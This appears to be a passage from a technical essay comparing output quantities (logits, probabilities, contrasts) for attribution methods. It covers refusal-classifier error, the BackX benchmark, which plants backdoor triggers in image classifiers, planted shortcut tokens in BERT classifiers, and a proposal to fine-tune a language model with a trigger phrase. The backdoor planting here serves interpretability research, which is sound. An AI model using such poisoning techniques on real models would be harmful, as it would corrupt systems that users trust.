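Suppose a classifier detects a fraction s of refusals and wrongly flags a fraction u of other answers. If s and u stay the same when an input part is removed, the measured effect of removing it is s − u times the true effect. All the scores shrink by the same factor, so the ranking is unchanged apart from sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues report that one of their classifiers, GuardReasoner-8B, detected 95.9% of refusals in a human-labelled dataset and wrongly flagged 5.8% of other answers. With these rates, the scores would be about 10% too small, and dividing by 0.901 would correct them.

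The more serious errors are those that vary with the prompt. If r′, s′ and u′ are the values after removing an input part, its measured effect is

(s − u)(r − r′) + r′(s − s′) + (1 − r′)(u − u′)

The first term is the true effect, reduced in size. The other two come from the input's effect on the classifier's accuracy. In the invented example, suppose a classifier detects every "I can't" and never flags "Sure", but detects only 30% of the answers that begin with "Sorry". It classifies 86% of the answers to the full prompt correctly. Yet the style cue, which has no effect on refusal, scores 0.35, slightly higher than the topic cue's 0.345.

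High overall accuracy in the classifier doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of the inputs. Checking the classifier on answers to both the original and the altered prompts is more informative, especially when removing a word changes the style of the answer.

The direction of a judge model's errors can also affect which inputs seem to cause refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a human labelled 100 answers, chosen mainly from the types that judges were likely to get wrong. Two judge models agreed on 89 of these answers, and their label matched the human's on 81. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the answer a refusal and the human labelled it compliance. If such errors are concentrated in cautious or partial answers, an input that makes the model more cautious without making it refuse will seem to cause refusals.

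Errors can be even larger when a scorer is meant to measure something other than refusal but refusals affect its score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) applied several measures of biased or offensive content to refusals. On one of its two datasets, a judge based on a small Gemma model flagged 98.4% of the refusals as biased, while one based on Mistral flagged 1.6%. Toxic-bert, a classifier for toxic language, flagged none. HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words, flagged every refusal because the program split "I can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in the dictionary. If f is the HurtLex score, an attribution could credit a word with making the answer offensive when the word actually made the model refuse politely.

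## Tests in which the responsible input is known

Attributions for different output quantities can disagree. One way to learn which quantity most often leads to the real cause is to use cases where the responsible input is known in advance. Some researchers have built such cases by training a model to react to a planted pattern or by placing objects in known parts of an image. The usual test, which removes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how far the output falls, can't settle the choice because the tester has to pick an output quantity in which to measure the fall.

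### Removal tests depend on their own score

A deletion test removes inputs from the highest-scoring to the lowest and tracks the output, which should drop early if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order, so the output should rise early under a good ranking.

The three-input model shows how the result depends on the score. The logit attribution for breed A ranks fur first, while the log-probability attribution ranks the marking first. Setting the inputs to zero in each order gives:

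| Removed so far | Logit, fur first | Logit, marking first | Probability, fur first | Probability, marking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| One input | 2 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.498 |
| Fur and marking | 0 | 0 | 0.468 | 0.468 |

The logit falls faster when the fur is removed first, while the probability falls faster when the marking is removed first, so each ranking does better on the test that uses its own quantity. With erasure, this is always true of the first step, because an input's erasure score is defined as the fall in f when that input is removed.

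Published versions of the deletion and insertion tests measure different outputs. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses the probability of the target class, and trains a network to produce attributions that do well on both tests. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) uses the logit, because the probability also depends on the scores of other classes. The same attributions could therefore rank well on one paper's tests and badly on the other's.

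The best ranking of inputs also depends on how the test removes them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, if the test adds random noise to the removed inputs, the best possible ranking is by the model's weights, which are the plain gradient. If the test sets inputs to zero instead, removing input i changes the output by xᵢwᵢ, so the best ranking comes from gradient × input.

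Nguyen recommends measuring the change in the same quantity that the attribution explains. This is a sensible way to check whether a method works for a given f, but it can't help us choose between two quantities, because each would have its own test.

### Planting a trigger in an image classifier

When a trigger is planted in a model, the responsible input is known without relying on any output score. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) built such a test, BackX, in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. It uses a known kind of attack, in which an attacker adds a pattern to some of the training images and changes their labels to one target class. The trained model then behaves normally on clean images but assigns almost any image with the pattern to the target class.

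BackX has five steps:

1. Plant a trigger by retraining a classifier on partly altered data.
2. Run the classifier on test images with and without the trigger.
3. Attribute the target class's score for the image with the trigger.
4. Take the top-ranked k% of pixels and replace them with the same pixels from the clean image.
5. Check how many of the trigger's pixels were among them, and whether the classifier still predicts the target class.

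Most of the tests use a watermark that covers a fixed region. The clean and watermarked versions of an image are identical outside that region, so replacing watermarked pixels with clean ones removes the trigger only if the watermark's pixels are ranked highly. Yang and colleagues also prefer replacing pixels to deleting them because the restored image stays close to the images the model was trained on. For two of the datasets, they added a second attack, ISSBA, which puts a different invisible pattern in each image.

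The datasets are CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes of small photographs, the traffic-sign collection GTSRB, and ImageNet. For a half-transparent watermark, the classifiers performed as follows before and after retraining:

| Dataset | Trigger works, before | Trigger works, after | Accuracy on clean images, before | Accuracy on clean images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 100.0% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
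| GTSRB | 0.1% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 99.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |

The trigger is therefore about as clear a cause as an experiment can provide. Two measures show how well an attribution finds it. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the top k%. Attack success rate is the share of restored images that the model still assigns to the target class, so lower is better. Only trigger recall is independent of the model's output, though attack success rate uses the model's decision rather than a particular score.

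A further measure tracks how much of the trigger's effect on a class's score remains after restoration:

(f(restored) − f(clean)) / (f(triggered) − f(clean))

For the target class, this measure is 1 if the trigger still has its full effect and 0 if the restoration has undone it. Yang and colleagues combine it with a matching measure of how far the true class's score has recovered. They compute both measures with logits and again with probabilities.

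### What BackX found

Yang and colleagues tested nine attribution methods in three groups. They ran each method on the target class's logit and on its probability and compared the results:

| Group | Methods | Quantity that did better |
|---|---|---|
| CAM-based | Grad-CAM, FullGrad | Probability |
| Gradient-based | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM | Mixed for attack success, logit for trigger recall |
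| Integration-based | Integrated Gradients, IG-Uniform, AGI, LPI | Logit |

FullGrad adds the gradients of the network's constant terms. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Guided Grad-CAM sharpens a Grad-CAM map with a pixel-level map. The last three integration-based methods change the baseline or the path of Integrated Gradients.

Yang and colleagues chose probabilities for the CAM-based methods and logits for the other two groups in their later experiments. They published the comparison as charts of differences, without a table of values, so the direction of each result is clearer than its size.

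They suggest that CAM-based methods need the information about other classes that probabilities contain, while logits preserve more of the evidence for a class's location. Oh and Noh would also expect CAM maps to improve, but because the probability removes any shift common to all the logits.

The form of the softmax suggests a more specific reason for the gradient-based results. The gradient of the target's probability contrasts the target with the other classes, and the strongest of these is probably the true class, because the real object is still in the picture. Pixels that support the true class then get large negative scores. Yang and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute value throughout this comparison, because they had found that gradient-based methods did better that way. This moves the object's pixels towards the top of the ranking, where they displace the trigger's pixels. The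 logit's gradient does not include this evidence for the true class. If this explanation is right, the result depends as much on discarding the sign as on using logits.

It doesn't explain the integration-based results, because those methods kept the signs of their attributions. Saturation could be responsible, since a probability can rise mostly within a short stretch of the path, and Yang and colleagues used only 50 points in total for each attribution. Three of the four methods divided these among several paths, with 5 or 10 points on each. Repeating the test with many more points would show whether probabilities then perform as well.

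The gap between logits and probabilities shrank as the number of classes increased. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, whose denominator has more terms when there are more classes. But a larger denominator doesn't by itself make the two attributions alike, and these models still give the target class most of the probability. The maps for the many unlikely classes may instead largely cancel each other out, as Eriksson and colleagues suggested for confident predictions. With only three datasets, it's also hard to separate the effect of the number of classes from the effects of image size and type.

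The methods kept the same preferences whether Yang and colleagues measured the undoing of the trigger in logits or in probabilities. This makes sense for a trigger that controls the prediction almost completely. The same result is less likely to hold for ordinary images, where the evidence for a class is spread over many features that also affect other classes.

Yang and colleagues also tried a contrastive output, citing the paper in which Wang and Wang introduced the weighted contrast. The contrastive output performed about as well as their chosen quantities for FullGrad and the integration-based methods, but worse for "CAM and Gradient-based methods". In their summary of the same experiment, however, they list CAM-based methods among those for which contrast did particularly well.

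The algebra makes a poor result for Grad-CAM surprising. If the test used the weighted contrast, which explains the log-odds, Grad-CAM should rank the pixels exactly as it does for the probability. A difference could come from rounding when the probability is very close to 1, or from using another of Wang and Wang's contrasts, such as the one with the average rival.

The paper also describes its final settings inconsistently. The main text lists logits for the integration-based methods, but an appendix on settings lists probabilities. The appendix with example heatmaps uses logits for CAM-based methods and probabilities for gradient-based ones, the reverse of the main text. These inconsistencies concern later experiments, so they don't undermine the direct comparison of logits and probabilities, but they make the overall ranking of the nine methods harder to interpret.

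In that ranking, gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10 and integration-based methods on GTSRB. A more visible watermark was not easier to find. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model needs less fine-tuning of its weights to learn an obvious pattern.

### Letting classes compete for pixels

BackX gives some support to using logits. In a separate line of work, researchers blame logits for heatmaps that highlight too much. This work began when Gupta and Arora (2019) noticed, in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, that a network's heatmaps for different classes can look alike. Given a handwritten 3, their network produced heatmaps for "3", "5" and "7" that all clearly showed the 3.

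Their remedy is to compute a gradient × input map for every class and compare the maps at each pixel. A class's map keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. All other scores are set to zero.

Comparing scores across classes makes sense only if the maps share a scale, and Gupta and Arora use completeness to justify this. In a network with ReLU units and no constant terms, multiplying the input by λ multiplies each logit by λ:

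f(λx) = λf(x)

Differentiating with respect to λ and setting λ to 1 gives x · ∇f(x) = f(x), so each class's scores add up to its logit. Gupta and Arora can then treat a pixel's scores as votes for the classes. The image classifier VGG-19 has constant terms, but they found the sum was still roughly proportional to the logit.

The competition between classes for each pixel was designed to pass a sanity check that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. An attribution fails the check if its maps barely change. With k classes and random weights, each class has about a 1 in k chance of winning a pixel, so a map for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes becomes almost blank. Passing shows that the map depends on the trained weights. It is weak evidence that the map identifies the right cause, because the competition would blank out a random network's maps whatever the trained network relied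 on.

Under this rule, a small change in one score can also cause a large change in another. In the three-input model, fur scores 3 for both breeds, and breed A keeps its score because the two are tied. If fur scored 3.01 for breed B, breed A's score for fur would fall from 3 to 0.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, replace this rule with a gradual one. In the version revised in February 2026, they call the use of logits "a main cause" of unspecific heatmaps and report improvements of up to a factor of two, across 18 attribution methods and seven architectures. The original version, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, sets out the procedure for a chosen set of classes K:

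1. Compute a map for every class in K.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax to the classes' scores, after dividing them by 0.1 to sharpen the differences. This gives each class a weight at that pixel.
3. Multiply each score by its weight, and set it to zero unless the weight exceeds an equal share, 1/|K|, by more than 0.01.

Suppose four classes give a pixel scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0. The first two classes each get a weight of 0.48, above the equal share of 0.25, so each keeps a score of 0.14. If all four scores were 0.3, every weight would be 0.25 and the pixel would disappear from all the maps. A feature that a few related classes share can therefore remain in their maps, whereas subtracting one of those classes' maps from another's would remove it.

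This softmax acts on attribution scores, so the procedure differs from attributing a probability. Walter and colleagues note that people usually attribute logits because the softmax is too flat where the model is confident. Their method attributes each class's logit and then compares the maps. The final scores do not decompose any single f and no longer satisfy completeness.

The choice of K matters in the same way as the choice of a foil. These are the results for breed A in the three-input model, applying the three steps directly to the gradient × input scores:

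| Classes compared | Fur | Marking | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed A and breed B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Breed A and teapot | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

With all three classes, fur keeps half its score because breed B is the only other class it supports. The log-probability attribution gave fur only a hundredth of the marking's score because it weights the other classes by their probability, whereas here every class in K has equal weight. When there is no obvious set of classes, Walter and colleagues suggest using the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the single most probable and the least probable.

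### The grid-pointing game

Walter and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on a game that they take from *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They combined random ImageNet pictures into 12,500 grids of two by two. If one quadrant shows a zebra, the map for "zebra" should fall in that quadrant. The score is the share of positive attribution that does, which would be 0.25 for an evenly spread map. These are the results from the original version of the paper:

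| Method | ResNet-50, plain | ResNet-50, with competition | Vision Transformer, plain | Vision Transformer, with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Gradient × input | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Competition between classes helped every method, and it helped Guided Backpropagation most. This method discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network. Without the competition, its maps hardly depend on the class. For one picture, the maps for "coffee mug" and "beer glass" were nearly identical. Comparing the classes brings out the small differences between their maps.

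For this test, K was the four classes in the grid, so the procedure used information that the plain maps lacked about which other objects were in the picture. The game rewards comparing the target with those objects. A fairer test of the claim about logits would give a second method the same information, for example by attributing the target's probability among the four classes. The original version of the paper doesn't compare the procedure with attributions of a probability or a logit difference. Its results show that comparing classes helps to locate objects, but not that the logit caused the problem.

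The gains were smaller on photographs from the COCO dataset, which show several objects in natural scenes. On ResNet-50, the average share of attribution inside the right object rose by only 0.04.

On insertion tests, the competition changed ResNet-50's softmax-based scores by only 0.01 or 0.02, and it lowered several scores on other networks. With ConvNeXt, the score for Guided Grad-CAM fell from 0.62 to 0.51. Walter and colleagues give the plausible explanation that the test gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, while theirs might highlight only the handle of a mug.

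In an example with a zebra and a bison, the classifier gave "zebra" a probability of 1.00. When Walter and colleagues removed the pixels that plain Guided Backpropagation highlighted for "bison", the probability of "zebra" fell to 0.00. When they instead removed the pixels highlighted after the competition, it fell only to 0.97. Tracking only the probability of "bison", which was near zero throughout, would not have revealed this difference.

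The correct answer is also less certain in a grid than in BackX. The researchers know where the zebra is, but the classifier's zebra score could depend partly on grass in another quadrant. Yang and colleagues object to tests of this kind because labelled object positions give only partial information about what the model used.

### Do the two results conflict?

The results agree less than the main claims suggest. They agree on Grad-CAM, which did better with the probability in BackX and with class comparisons in the tests by Walter and colleagues. For Integrated Gradients, the logit did better than the probability in BackX, while Walter and colleagues improved the logit maps by comparing them across classes. These findings could both be true, because the original tests by Walter and colleagues did not apply Integrated Gradients to a probability.

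The test images may explain some of the remaining difference. A planted trigger supports only one class, so the target's logit map contains little evidence shared with other classes, and comparing the target with those classes can add irrelevant evidence from the real object. In a grid of four photographs, several objects can share features such as fur or legs. The logit for "zebra" responds to some of these features in the wrong quadrants, and comparing it with the other classes removes those responses.

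This is a hypothesis that neither group tested, but *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports a result that fits it. Its maps are made by covering random parts of a picture and crediting the visible parts with the classifier's score, so irrelevant areas get credit when they happen to be visible along with the object. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the area containing the cat got little of this mistaken credit in the map for "dog", because showing the cat raised the probability of "cat" and so lowered the probability of "dog". Showing an irrelevant area with no competing object did not lower the probability in this way.

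A more direct test would plant two trigger patterns in one classifier, one that raises the scores of classes A and B equally and one that raises only A's. Both patterns would help explain why the classifier chose A at all, but only the second would help explain why it chose A rather than B. If the hypothesis is right, attributions of A's logit should identify both patterns well, and attributions of contrastive scores should be better at isolating the second.

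### Planted triggers in language models

Planted triggers have an advantage over BLiMP sentences, in which the marked words are ones that a grammarian would choose. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied the idea to text classifiers built from BERT and from an LSTM, an older type of network. They trained the models on film reviews and online comments, plus extra examples in which made-up tokens determined the label. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

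- A single token gives away the label.
- A token gives away the label only if another special token is present.
- Two tokens give away the label by their order.

The trained models were right on at least 99.7% of the test examples with shortcuts, while models without this training scored 50%. The planted tokens were therefore the only useful evidence. Bastings and colleagues measured how many of these tokens were at the top of each ranking, and how far down the ranking one had to go to find them all.

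They ran the gradient norm, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on both logits and probabilities, noting that nobody seemed to have measured the effect of this choice. They list it among the settings that can significantly affect how well a method does. The design of the classifiers limits where it can matter, though. Each model turns a single score f into a probability with the sigmoid function:

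p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

This makes f the log-odds of the class. The gradient norm and gradient × input must therefore rank the tokens identically for both quantities, and only a method that combines many inputs, such as Integrated Gradients, can rank them differently.

The experiment therefore compares log-odds with probabilities and cannot show whether raw logits mislead when a model has thousands of possible outputs.

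*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments on large language models, but it traces behaviour to training examples instead of words in the prompt. In those experiments, a score matched to the behaviour of interest could reveal relevant training examples that the default choice, the loss, obscured.

Li and colleagues also separated this effect from errors in the attribution method. They used a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute exactly how a small training step on one example would change the output. The logit and the loss still ranked the training examples differently. A "soft margin", which always rises when the loss falls, gave the same ranking as the loss. Erasure scores likewise give the same ranking for two quantities that always rise and fall together, such as the probability and the log-probability.

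No one seems to have used a planted trigger to compare how different output quantities are attributed to a generative model's prompt. A researcher could fine-tune a model so that a rare phrase makes it give a particular answer, then attribute that answer's logit, log-probability, log-odds and logit difference from the usual answer, keeping the method and baseline the same. For each quantity, the researcher would measure how often the phrase ranks first. Adding a second phrase that makes both answers more likely would also test whether the logit difference removes shared evidence, as the algebra implies.
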